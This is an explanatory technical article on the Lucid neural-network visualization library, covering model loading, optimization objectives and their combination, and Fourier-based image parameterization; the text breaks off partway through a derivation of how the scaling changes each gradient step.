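# The Lucid library for neural network visualization: objectives, image parameterizations, transformations and pretrained models

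## What Lucid is and how to load a network into it

Lucid is an open-source Python library for studying neural networks that process images. Google researchers released it in March 2018. Its main use is feature visualization, which means generating an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network to show what that part responds to. Lucid runs on TensorFlow 1, the first generation of Google's machine-learning framework. This dependence explains much of its design and most of the trouble people have running it now.

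The networks Lucid visualizes are stacks of layers, most of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and computes one number, called an activation, per filter at every position. A channel is one filter at all positions, and a neuron is one channel at a single position, so a layer with 256 channels on a 28-by-28 grid has about 200,000 neurons. Training sets the filters' weights, and nobody decides in advance what any filter should detect.

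Feature visualization is a way to find out afterwards. For every pixel of an input image, one can compute how a small change would raise or lower a given activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and use those derivatives to adjust the image over and over. If $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ the activation and $\eta$ a small step size, the simplest version repeats

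$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Training uses derivatives too, but it changes the weights and leaves the images alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

One could instead search a dataset for the photographs that activate a channel most, but it can be hard to tell which part of a photograph the channel responds to. If the top twenty all show a dog on a lawn, the channel may respond to the dog, its fur or the grass. Olah and colleagues argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates the causes of an activation from things that only occur alongside them, since grass should appear in the optimized image only if it raises the activation. However, the simple procedure above tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the channel strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable, and much of Lucid exists to prevent this.

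### From DeepDream to Lucid

The code descends from DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that amplified whatever a layer of a network already found in an image. The 2017 article, in the online journal Distill, applied the same technique to individual neurons and channels. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid on 6 March 2018 in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, together with a second Distill article. That article combined feature visualization with other methods to trace how a network reaches a decision, such as how a floppy-ear detector raises the probability of "Labrador retriever". Olah and Satyanarayan also released notebooks for Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser, so that readers could reproduce the figures by pressing a button.

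Its developers describe Lucid in the tutorial as "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream" with more flexible parts. Apart from the network itself there are three. The objective is the quantity that the optimization raises. The parameterization is the set of numbers from which Lucid computes the image, which need not be pixels. The transformations are random shifts, scalings and rotations under which the image must still activate its target. A user can replace any one of these without touching the code of the others, and can also ignore them all, because each has a default:

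```python
import lucid.modelzoo.vision_models as models
import lucid.optvis.render as render

model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The last line generates an image that activates channel 476 of one layer. The two lines before it load the network, and are this short because of how TensorFlow 1 works.

### Graphs, sessions and frozen graphs

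In TensorFlow 1, the line `c = a + b` adds an operation to a computation graph, the full list of operations that the program may later run, whereas ordinary Python would compute the sum immediately. To get a value, the program opens a session and requests a particular result, and the session runs only the parts of the graph that the result depends on. A placeholder marks where data will enter the graph.

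This approach is nearly ideal for Lucid, although many programmers found it awkward and TensorFlow 2 dropped it as the default. A stored graph is data, so one program can splice it into another. TensorFlow's `import_graph_def` function accepts a table of substitutions, which Lucid uses to replace the network's normal input with the image under construction. The numbers that describe the image, the random transformations and the entire network then form a single graph, so TensorFlow can compute the derivative of any activation with respect to those numbers.

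Every operation in the graph also has a name. In the course notebook *lecture 4*, a few lines of code import a pretrained Inception network, print the names of all its operations, and fetch the input and the final probabilities by name. Lucid reads hidden layers the same way, so it doesn't need the Python code that built the network, and nobody has to rewrite the network to expose those layers.

Lucid needs the network's weights, and it works from frozen graphs, which include them. During training, TensorFlow keeps the weights as variables and saves them in checkpoint files separate from the graph. The DAVE Developer's Wiki explains that freezing merges the two into one `.pb` file, in which the weights are constants, and discards the data needed only to resume training.

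### The modelzoo and InceptionV1

Most users never freeze a network themselves, because Lucid comes with a modelzoo, a collection of pretrained vision networks that share one interface. Version 0.3 has 27 of them. Each is a Python class in which `load_graphdef()` reads the network's frozen graph, `show_graph()` draws it, `layers` lists its layers and `labels` holds the names of the categories it can predict. The `nets_factory` module has a dictionary of all the classes, along with the dataset each network was trained on, so a researcher can loop over the whole collection. The developers wanted people to test their visualization techniques on more than one network, which is sensible because a result from a single network may be a quirk of that network.

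The layer names are less uniform. InceptionV1 uses short names, with `conv2d0` to `conv2d2` for the early convolutions and `mixed3a` through `mixed5b` for the Inception modules, plus some pooling layers in between. An Inception module runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels. The ending `_pre_relu` selects the values before the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a channel is negative everywhere on the starting image, its derivative after the ReLU is zero, so the optimizer has no gradient to follow. In InceptionV4_slim, a similar mixed layer is named `InceptionV4/InceptionV4/Mixed_6b/concat`.

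In a string passed to `render_vis`, the number after the colon is a channel, so `concat:0` selects channel 0. In TensorFlow, `name:0` means the first output of an operation, so someone who copies a tensor name ending in `:0` from TensorFlow may visualize channel 0 by mistake.

Most Lucid examples use InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains this choice by saying that the network's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons not yet understood at the time. Another reason is that the appendix to the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* has pictures of the channels in every layer from 3a to 5b, so users can look up a channel for comparison. Later research studied the same network. For example, *A guided tour of the first five layers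 of InceptionV1* sorts its first 1,056 neurons into groups (the word "neuron" there covers what Lucid users would call a channel).

Researchers settled on this network partly because it gave good pictures, so it works well for learning the method but is a poor guide to how readable other networks will be.

### Importing another network

For a network outside the modelzoo, the developers of Lucid recommend exporting it once with `Model.save` and reading it back with `Model.load`. The user builds the inference graph, meaning the version that makes predictions, restores the trained weights and saves within the same session:

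```python
import tensorflow as tf
from lucid.modelzoo.vision_models import Model

with tf.Graph().as_default(), tf.Session():
    photos = tf.placeholder(tf.float32, [None, 224, 224, 3], name="photos")
    # build the network on `photos` and restore its weights here
    Model.save("my_network.pb",
               input_name="photos",
               output_names=["Softmax"],
               image_shape=[224, 224, 3],
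               image_value_range=[-1, 1])

model = Model.load("my_network.pb")
```

The call takes four pieces of metadata besides the file name:

- `input_name` is the operation that receives the image. Lucid needs it for the substitution described above.
- `output_names` marks where the network ends, which determines what goes into the saved file.
- `image_shape` gives height, width and number of colour channels. Only some visualizations use it.
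- `image_value_range` gives the numbers that the network expects for the darkest and the brightest pixel.

`Model.suggest_save_args()` can guess the first three. It takes the graph's only placeholder as the input, reads the shape from it, and suggests every softmax operation (the step that turns scores into probabilities) as an output. It leaves the value range blank for the user to fill in.

Both the guessed values and any that a user makes up are worth checking before use. If the program has created a TensorFlow `Saver` to restore its weights, the last operation in the graph probably belongs to the saver and should not be passed as the output. If it is, the exported file contains instructions for assigning values to variables that freezing has turned into constants, and the import fails with an error because TensorFlow got a `float` where it expected a `float_ref`. Keras, the high-level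 interface to TensorFlow, does not register its session as the default, so the call to `Model.save` has to be inside `with K.get_session().as_default():`.

`Model.load` always returns a model with an empty layer list, even when the import succeeds. People chose the layers listed in the modelzoo by hand, and those layers also come with records of how they respond to ImageNet, which an automatic import could not produce without the dataset. Users can still visualize a layer without any of this if they know its name.

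To get a layer list, a user can write a subclass of `Model` by hand. In the forum question *can lucid visualize mobilenet v3 squeeze excite blocks*, a programmer wrote one for MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, by setting the file path, input name, shape and value range. Images appeared only after the programmer removed the squeeze-and-excite blocks, which rescale whole channels, so correct metadata does not guarantee a working visualization.

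### When the code runs and the picture is wrong

A wrong `image_value_range` gives no obvious sign of failure, unlike a bad `float_ref`, and Lucid's developers call it the most common cause of bugs in feature visualization.

Suppose a network expects values in [-117, 138]. This is what comes out when its builders take ordinary pixels from 0 to 255 and subtract 117, roughly the average brightness. Lucid's own images run from 0 to 1, and Lucid stretches them to the range that the user has declared. With lower limit $l$ and upper limit $h$, a pixel $x$ becomes

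$$v = l + x\,(h - l)$$

With the correct setting, black becomes -117, mid-grey 10.5 and white 138. If the user declares [0, 1] by mistake, black becomes 0 and white becomes 1, which correspond to brightness levels 117 and 118 on the original scale. The network therefore always receives an almost uniform grey with about 0.4% of the normal contrast. The program still computes activations and derivatives and produces an image, but it displays that image at full contrast, so it looks very different from what the network received.

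Smaller mistakes can be harder to spot. If a network trained on pixel values in [-1, 1] is given values in [0, 1], it receives half the contrast and nothing darker than mid-grey, but the resulting picture may well look plausible. Documentation often omits the range. The *Failure Modes* page of Lucid's wiki suggests finding a script that runs the network on ordinary photographs and checking what it does to the pixels first. Another simple test is to classify a few photographs with the imported model. If a normally good classifier cannot recognize a cat, the range is the first thing to check.

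The wiki also lists several other checks. The user may have exported the training graph by accident. This matters most with batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. In inference mode it uses fixed statistics from training, but in training mode it uses the statistics of the current batch. Here that batch is the generated image itself, so each change to the image also changes the network's scaling. Some builders also rotate the hues of their training photographs so heavily that the network learns to ignore colour, which gives the visualizations strange colours.

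The choice of layer also affects the result. Right after a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, features tend to form clumps. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running sum of the earlier outputs. The developers advise visualizing a block's output before this addition, because afterwards each channel mixes the block's contribution with those of all earlier blocks. For a first attempt, a plain convolutional layer is the safest choice.

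### Running Lucid today

Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2. The tutorial checks the TensorFlow version and stops if it does not begin with 1. Lucid also does not install TensorFlow by default, because TensorFlow had separate packages for machines with and without a graphics processor, and installing one could conflict with a copy already there. That was reasonable in 2018, but now `pip install lucid` can succeed even when the installed version of TensorFlow is one that Lucid does not run on.

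The notebooks have the most compatibility problems. They once needed no setup because Colab had a command for switching to TensorFlow 1. Colab no longer supports that command, so at least one fork of Lucid was changed to run on TensorFlow 2. Some notebooks also contain Python 2 code. The modelzoo notebook uses `print ""`, which is a syntax error in Python 3, and the tutorial joins ranges with `range(-10,10) + range(-5,5)`, where Python 3 needs `list()` around each range.

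Nobody is going to fix this upstream, because the owners archived the repository on 10 April 2024, which made it read-only. In the import guide, written around 2019, they had promised that a saved model would still be easy to visualize "five years from now". Volunteers maintained the library, with a warning that it was research code and not an official Google product. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source repositories, dates the last change to 6 February 2023 and lists 85 open issues.

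Two projects bring the approach to PyTorch, the framework that most researchers now use. PyTorch normally runs each operation as Python reaches it, so it has no stored graph to splice, and a port has to record each layer's output while the network runs. Lucent is a direct port that keeps Lucid's structure and almost all of its commands. A later fork of Lucent improves on Lucid in one respect, with a function called `get_model_layers` that lists the layers of any network automatically.

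Lucent is also poorly maintained. The newest release on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page is 0.1.8, from 1 May 2021, and the README still describes the package as "pre-alpha". A programmer who forked Lucent for teaching reports that the original seems abandoned and no longer works with Colab's versions of PyTorch and the image library kornia. The fork with the layer function needs Python 3.9 or newer. According to Lucent's *Installation* page, users should install this fork from its repository because the packaged version is the older original.

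The other successor, the optim module of PyTorch's interpretability library Captum, has closer ties to the 2017 article. According to Captum's description of the module, Ludwig Schubert, who co-wrote the article, had the initial idea, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim built it with help from Chris Olah and Narine Kokhlikyan. The module also has more features, including tools for tracing the connections between neurons and for measuring the colour statistics of a dataset.

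But optim seems to have stalled before release. Captum's *Pull requests* page listed eleven proposed changes labelled "Optim-wip", all from April to June 2022, that were still open in October 2023. Captum itself is still maintained. Its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page lists Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or newer as requirements, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* shows that version 0.8.0 added methods that trace predictions back to training data and input features, which are different techniques from feature visualization. It is safer to treat optim as an unfinished branch than to expect it in the installed package. The remaining options in 2026 are a maintained fork of Lucent for new work, or an old Python environment with TensorFlow 1 for reproducing published Lucid results exactly.

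### Channel numbers do not transfer

People who move to PyTorch may also find that channel numbers no longer match, because a channel number has meaning only within a single set of trained weights. When the same architecture is trained twice from different random starting points, a curve detector at channel 476 in one copy may be at channel 12 in the other, or have no counterpart.

The fork's documentation loads GoogLeNet from torchvision, PyTorch's own collection of vision networks, and visualizes `inception4a:476`. This is a different channel of a different network from the `mixed4a_pre_relu:476` in Lucid's tutorial, despite the similar name. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* puts batch normalization, a technique introduced after the GoogLeNet paper, after every convolution. It also uses 3-by-3 filters where the original design has 5-by-5 ones, and a comment in the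 code calls this a known bug. Lucid's InceptionV1 has the 5-by-5 filters and no batch normalization, so the two networks cannot have the same weights.

The description of the weights in the torchvision code as "ported from the original paper" is misleading. A more useful comment in an older version of the PyTorch file gives their source as TensorFlow, and they most likely belong to a separately trained TensorFlow copy. Lucent's `inceptionv1` keeps Lucid's layer names and is the better starting point for a comparison. Looking at the pictures in the 2017 appendix is a quick way to check that channel 476 of layer 4a is the intended one.

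## Choosing what to maximize: objectives and how they combine

After loading a network, the user chooses which quantity the image should maximize. Lucid represents this quantity as an `Objective`, a thin wrapper around a Python function. The function takes one argument, `T`, and returns a number. `T` looks up parts of the computation graph by name. For example, `T("mixed4a_pre_relu")` returns that layer's activations for the current image, in an array with axes for image, row, column and channel, and `T("input")` returns the image itself.

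This number is often named `loss` in Lucid's code, although higher is better. A comment in the Lucid notebook *Simple Activation Atlas* describes keeping the picture with the lowest loss, but the code below it keeps the one with the highest.

To write a new objective, a user puts the calculation in an inner function and the settings in an outer one:

```python
@objectives.wrap_objective
def centre_of_channel(layer_name, n):
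    def inner(T):
        acts = T(layer_name)
        shape = tf.shape(acts)
        return tf.reduce_mean(acts[:, shape[1] // 2, shape[2] // 2, n])
    return inner
```

The decorator `wrap_objective` turns the result into an `Objective`. Lucent, the PyTorch port, needs parentheses after the decorator's name. Most users never write their own objective, because a string of the form `"layer:n"` is shorthand for the built-in channel objective. For example, `"mixed4a_pre_relu:476"` means the same as `objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476)`.

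Python's `+`, `-` and multiplication by a number also work on objectives. The expression `f + c * g` makes a new objective that evaluates both functions on the same `T`. Its gradient is

$$\nabla(f + c\,g) = \nabla f + c\,\nabla g$$

so the weight $c$ sets how hard the second part pulls on the image. For a long list of objectives, Lucent's *Custom Objectives* recommends `Objective.sum(...)` over Python's own `sum`, which buries the description in nested brackets.

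### Neurons, channels, layers and classes

Let $a_{x,y,z}$ be the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x,y)$ on a grid of $H \times W$ positions, let $h_{x,y}$ be the vector of all channels at that position, and let $\ell_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ before the softmax, called a logit. The common objectives are then:

| Objective | Quantity to raise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_{x,y,z}$ |
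| Channel | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}$ |
| Direction $v$ | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} h_{x,y}\cdot v$ |
| DeepDream layer | mean of $a_{x,y,z}^2$ over the whole layer |
| Class logit | $\ell_k$ |

The neuron objective uses the centre of the grid by default. An 8-by-8 grid has no exact centre, so the default is the lower right of the middle four positions. This objective is good for seeing one instance of a pattern at its natural size, but pixels too far away to affect the neuron get no gradient, so whatever appears there is meaningless.

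The channel objective averages a channel's activation over all positions. A convolutional filter responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image, so the optimized image repeats that pattern, as Lucent's *Native Objectives* explains. Olah and colleagues used this objective for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. The copies fill the frame but run into each other, which can make it hard to tell an object from a texture. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* defines the channel objective with a sum instead of a mean. The same image maximizes both, but on an 8-by-8 grid the sum is 64 times larger, which matters when the objective includes a second term with a fixed weight.

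The DeepDream objective squares every activation in a layer. The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the derivative of $a$, so stronger activations get more weight in the gradient. This suits DeepDream, which starts from an existing image. The objective gives an impression of a whole layer but doesn't show which channel caused which pattern. When applied before the ReLU, it also counts an activation of -50 as highly as one of +50. Xplique, an explanation library for Keras models, uses the mean absolute value by default, according to its *Feature Visualization* page. This gives weak and strong activations equal weight in the gradient.

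To visualize a class such as "Labrador retriever", a user can maximize either its logit or its probability. The probability comes from the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial \ell_k} = p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial \ell_j} = -p_k p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

The last derivative is negative, so an image can raise the probability of "Labrador" by removing evidence for other classes, without looking any more like a Labrador. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from logits, and they give this as the standard explanation for the difference. Another explanation they mention is that the softmax is hard to optimize through. If a thousand classes are equally likely, the derivative $p_k(1-p_k)$ is only about 0.001.

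Taking the logarithm partly separates the two explanations. The derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to $\ell_k$ is $1-p_k$, or 0.999 in the same example, so the gradient is no longer tiny, but lowering the other logits still increases the objective. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and found it no better than raw probabilities. That favours the standard explanation, though they report it as their experience and give no measurements. Maximizing logits also has a weakness, because a picture that maximizes one dog breed's logit may raise those of similar breeds just as much.

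Neuron and channel objectives usually maximize the value before the ReLU, where negative units still have a gradient. In a worked example in Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, one unit's weighted sum is about -3.02, so its output after the ReLU is 0. If the sum rose to -2, the output would still be 0.

### Directions

A direction is more general than a channel, because a vector $v$ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere just selects a channel. The plain objective is the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v$. Its weakness is that a large activation can score well while pointing mostly somewhere else. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter and colleagues therefore multiply it by a power of the cosine similarity, which measures the angle alone:

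$$(h_{x,y}\cdot v)\,\cos^n\theta = \frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h_{x,y}\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n}$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and $v = (1, 0)$. An image that produces activations (10, 10) has a dot product of 10, and one that produces (8, 0) has a dot product of 8, so the plain objective ranks the first higher. But the first image's activation vector is at 45 degrees to $v$. With $n = 4$, its score falls to 2.5, while the second image's score stays at 8. Cosine similarity alone would ignore magnitude, so even an activation of (0.01, 0) would get a perfect score.

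If $n$ is odd, the formula also gives a positive score to an image that points exactly away from $v$, because two minus signs cancel. The code in *Simple Activation Atlas* avoids this by replacing any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1. But that code averages over the layer's 512 channels instead of summing, and it divides by the length of $h$ but not the length of $v$, so its "cosine" is actually the cosine times $\lVert v\rVert/512$. Unless $v$ is longer than about 51, this value never rises above 0.1, so the code always uses 0.1 and the exponent only multiplies the plain dot product by a constant. Computing a true cosine first would fix this in any copy of the function.

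The notebook also whitens the direction $v$ to correct for channels that tend to be active together. It replaces $v$ with $Sv$, where $S = (A^\top A/N)^{-1}$ and the rows of $A$ are $N$ recorded activation vectors. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures but did not fully understand why.

Ports use the same names for different formulas. A programmer who forked Lucent changed its `direction_neuron` to the plain dot product to bring it closer to Lucid. Xplique's `direction` uses $n = 2$ by default, while the function in the Lucid notebook defaults to 1, and the notebook calls it with 4. Visualizing the same direction in two libraries can therefore produce different images, even with identical weights.

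### Adding two channels

Lucid's tutorial adds two channels of `mixed4a_pre_relu`:

```python
channel = lambda n: objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", n)
obj = channel(476) + channel(465)
```

After 512 steps, channel 476 scores 1150.8 and channel 465 scores 1785.3 when each is optimized alone, for a total of 2936.1. The joint image scores 2312.0, or 79% of that total. Some shortfall is normal because the best image for one channel is rarely the best for the other.

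The total doesn't show how much each channel contributes. If channel 465 still scored its full 1785.3, channel 476 would score only about 527, less than half of what it reaches alone. If 476 still reached its full score, 465 would score about 1161. Measuring the split requires recording each part of the objective separately during the run, as the code in *Simple Activation Atlas* does. The problem is clearer with another pair in one of Lucid's notebooks. In that notebook, channel 111 of `mixed4b` scores 791.3 and channel 476 scores 1146.8, while the two together reach 1272.9. An image that showed almost nothing but channel 476 could reach most of that total. In such cases, a larger weight on the weaker channel may help.

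Each of these scores comes from one run with a random start and random transformations. The two runs that maximized channel 476 alone scored 1150.8 and 1146.8, a difference of 0.3%, so chance probably doesn't explain a 21% shortfall. But two runs, made with different versions of Lucid, are too few to estimate the noise well, and a difference of a few percent between settings would need several repeats to confirm. Scores of different channels are not comparable, because each channel has its own scale, so channel 465's higher score doesn't mean its picture is better than 476's.

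Adding objectives together can produce sensible combinations. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got a black-and-white mosaic. Lucid also has `channel_interpolate`, which gradually shifts the weight from one channel to another across a batch of images. To make corresponding objects line up across the images, Olah and colleagues added a small alignment term, which penalizes differences between neighbouring images at a chosen layer, and let the images share part of their parameterization.

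### Making a batch of images differ

One optimized image may show only one of the things a channel responds to. For channel 143 of `mixed4a`, the single image in *Feature Visualization* looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all showed fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, broadly confirmed that the channel responds to fur.

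Comparing the images' activations position by position would not work well for this purpose, because the optimizer could make two images "different" by moving the same dog a little to the left. The diversity term uses a Gram matrix instead, an idea from style transfer, the technique of repainting one image in the style of another. For each image, with channels $i$ and $j$,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\,a_{x,y,j}$$

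An entry is large when two channels are strong at the same positions, and the sum discards where those positions are. One then flattens each image's matrix into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of images $p$ and $q$:

$$D = \sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_q)\rVert}$$

For Gram matrices each similarity lies between 0 and 1. The article defines its diversity term as $-D$ and adds it to the objective. Lucid's notebook has a minus sign in front instead:

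```python
target = objectives.channel("mixed5a_pre_relu", 9)
similarity = objectives.diversity("mixed5a")
render.render_vis(model, target - 100 * similarity,
                  param_f=lambda: param.image(128, batch=4))
```

Despite its name, `objectives.diversity` returns the similarity between images, so adding it to an objective makes them more alike.

With four images the double sum has 4 × 3 = 12 terms, since it counts each of the six pairs twice, and with eight images it has 56. If all four images were identical, $D$ would be 12 and the penalty 1,200, which is more than the notebook's final score of 745.2 (which already includes the penalty). Code that divides $D$ by the batch size would reduce this penalty to 300. The weight of 100 is therefore a starting point and needs adjusting when the batch size or the channel changes.

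For channel 9 of `mixed5a`, this method gives several kinds of balls, but it doesn't separate them cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls because the term rewards any difference, natural or not. The term can also add unrelated details such as eyes. An odd detail in one image of a batch is worth checking against photographs before anyone attributes it to the channel. Repeating the optimization from new starting points doesn't fully replace the term. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found that methods based on initialization or random sampling underestimate how varied a unit's preferred images are, even in fairly low layers.

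### Penalties

A penalty in Lucid is an objective with a negative weight. Lucid's notebook on high-frequency noise combines three of them with a channel:

```python
obj = objectives.channel("mixed4b_pre_relu", 452)
obj += -0.05 * objectives.L1(constant=.5)
obj += -0.25 * objectives.total_variation()
obj += -1.0 * objectives.blur_input_each_step()
```

The L1 term measures how far the pixels are from 0.5, so it pulls the image towards mid-grey wherever colour or contrast does not increase the channel's activation. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes noise. If these terms sum over pixels, doubling the image's width and height roughly quadruples the L1 penalty, while the channel's mean stays on the same scale. The notebook uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, and its penalty weights may be too high for larger ones.

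The blur term looks odd as an objective, because blurring is an operation on an image. The trick is to find a quantity whose gradient has the same effect. Let $b$ be a blurred copy of the image $x$, treated as a constant. The gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\lVert x-b\rVert^2$ is $x-b$, so a step of size 1 on $-k$ times this quantity gives

$$x \leftarrow x - k(x-b) = (1-k)\,x + k\,b$$

which is the update that Lucent's documentation gives for `blur_input_each_step`. At $k=1$ a plain gradient step would replace the image with its blurred copy. Lucid normally uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales every step, so a weight of -1 doesn't have exactly this effect.

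All of these penalties reduce noise, but total variation and blurring also weaken real edges, because edges are high-frequency too. Olah and colleagues preferred to change the image's parameterization, which leaves the objective unchanged.

### Should one visualize neurons or directions?

Single channels are the easiest thing to visualize in Lucid, but researchers have long disagreed about whether they are the right units for understanding a network. In 2017, Olah and colleagues showed that neuron 55 of `mixed4e` responds to cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units".

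Earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They chose their published examples by hand, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often random directions seem interpretable.

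To get directions from real data, Carter and colleagues recorded activations for a million ImageNet photographs, grouped similar activations and visualized the average of each group. They compared neurons to letters, which make up all English words, although readers learn more from the words themselves. By 2023 many researchers had stopped using individual neurons as their unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Research of this kind turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

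Several results from 2026 favour neurons again. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the famous examples from InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained variants of that network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved version. Cammarata attributes the difference to design faults that overloaded the late layers, but calls this account a working hypothesis.

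This evidence is the most relevant to Lucid because it concerns the same architecture. But the modelzoo contains the original network, with the faults, so a user who visualizes its late channels should still expect mixtures.

The other evidence comes from language models, where "neuron" means a hidden unit in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every word position separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the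 prediction loss by only 2.9%, although some neurons still had several unrelated roles. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons in language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they measured what a neuron adds to the model's output, while Lucid shows what input activates it. A neuron could respond to both cats and cars yet contribute only one concept each time, so their result doesn't rule out a Lucid image that mixes the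 two.

For the original InceptionV1, single channels are a sensible first choice of objective in the early and middle layers, along with a diverse batch of images to check whether a channel responds to a mixture of features. In the last layers, directions taken from the activations of real photographs are likely to be easier to interpret.

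## Describing the image: Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colour

Once the user has chosen an objective, Lucid needs a set of numbers that describe the image and that the optimizer can change. These can be the pixel values themselves, but optimizing them directly leads to high-frequency noise. Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. After a long run, some of what the neuron detects also appears, but the noise dominates.

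### Why raw pixels produce noise

Part of the cause is the way networks shrink images. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves along a row two pixels at a time. Its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows but pixel 4 lies in only one. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of contributions from all the windows that contain it. If these contributions are similar, pixels 3 and 5 get twice the gradient of pixel 4, and in two dimensions some pixels get four times the gradient of others. Max pooling is more extreme, because only the largest value in each patch affects the output and the rest get no gradient.

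The gradient therefore contains a checkerboard unrelated to what the neuron detects, and the optimizer adds some of it to the image at every step. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation for the noise, but say they don't fully understand it. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, images with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

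Lucid's default remedy is to change the coordinates in which the optimizer works, without any penalty terms in the objective.

### From random numbers to an image

Any image is a sum of waves. The Fourier transform computes one complex number per wave, called a coefficient, which encodes how strong the wave is and where its peaks lie. A wave's frequency $f$ is its number of cycles per pixel. In an image 128 pixels wide, a wave with $f = 1/128$ completes one cycle across the width, while a wave with $f = 0.5$ alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next.

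A call to `param.image(128)` builds the image in five steps:

1. Draw a small random complex number $z$ for each frequency in each of three colour channels.
2. Multiply it by a factor $s(f)$ that is larger for low frequencies.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives three numbers at every position.
4. Multiply these three numbers by a colour matrix to get red, green and blue.
5. Apply a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

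The optimizer changes only the numbers $z$. Counting real and imaginary parts separately, there are 49,920 of them, compared with 49,152 pixel values, so this description is no more compact than the pixels.

The constants below come from ryanholbrook's *Optimization Visualization* (2021), a port of Lucid's Fourier code to newer versions of TensorFlow. The random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.01, which is also Lucent's documented default. The port divides the result of step 3 by 4, with no reason given. With these values, the starting image is an almost uniform mid-grey, with variations typically well under 1% of the brightness range.

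For an image of width $w$ and height $h$, the scaling factor is

$$s(f) = \frac{\sqrt{wh}}{\max\left(f,\ 1/\max(w,h)\right)^{d}}$$

The maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero at $f = 0$, the component that sets the image's average level. For a 128 by 128 pixel image and the default $d = 1$, the factor falls from 128 × 128 = 16,384 at the lowest frequencies to 128 / 0.5 = 256 at $f = 0.5$, a ratio of 64.

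This choice is based on the statistics of photographs. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so they make poor coordinates. Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated if the correlation between two pixels depends only on their displacement, not on their position in the image. The strength of the waves in photographs falls roughly as $1/f$, so with $d = 1$ the optimizer can work with numbers of similar size at every frequency.

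### How the scaling changes each step

Let $c = s z$ be a coefficient of the image and $g$ the derivative of the objective with respect to $c$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $z$ is $s g$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $z$ by $\eta s g$, and therefore changes the image's coefficient by

$$\Delta c = s\,\Delta z = \eta\, s^2 g$$

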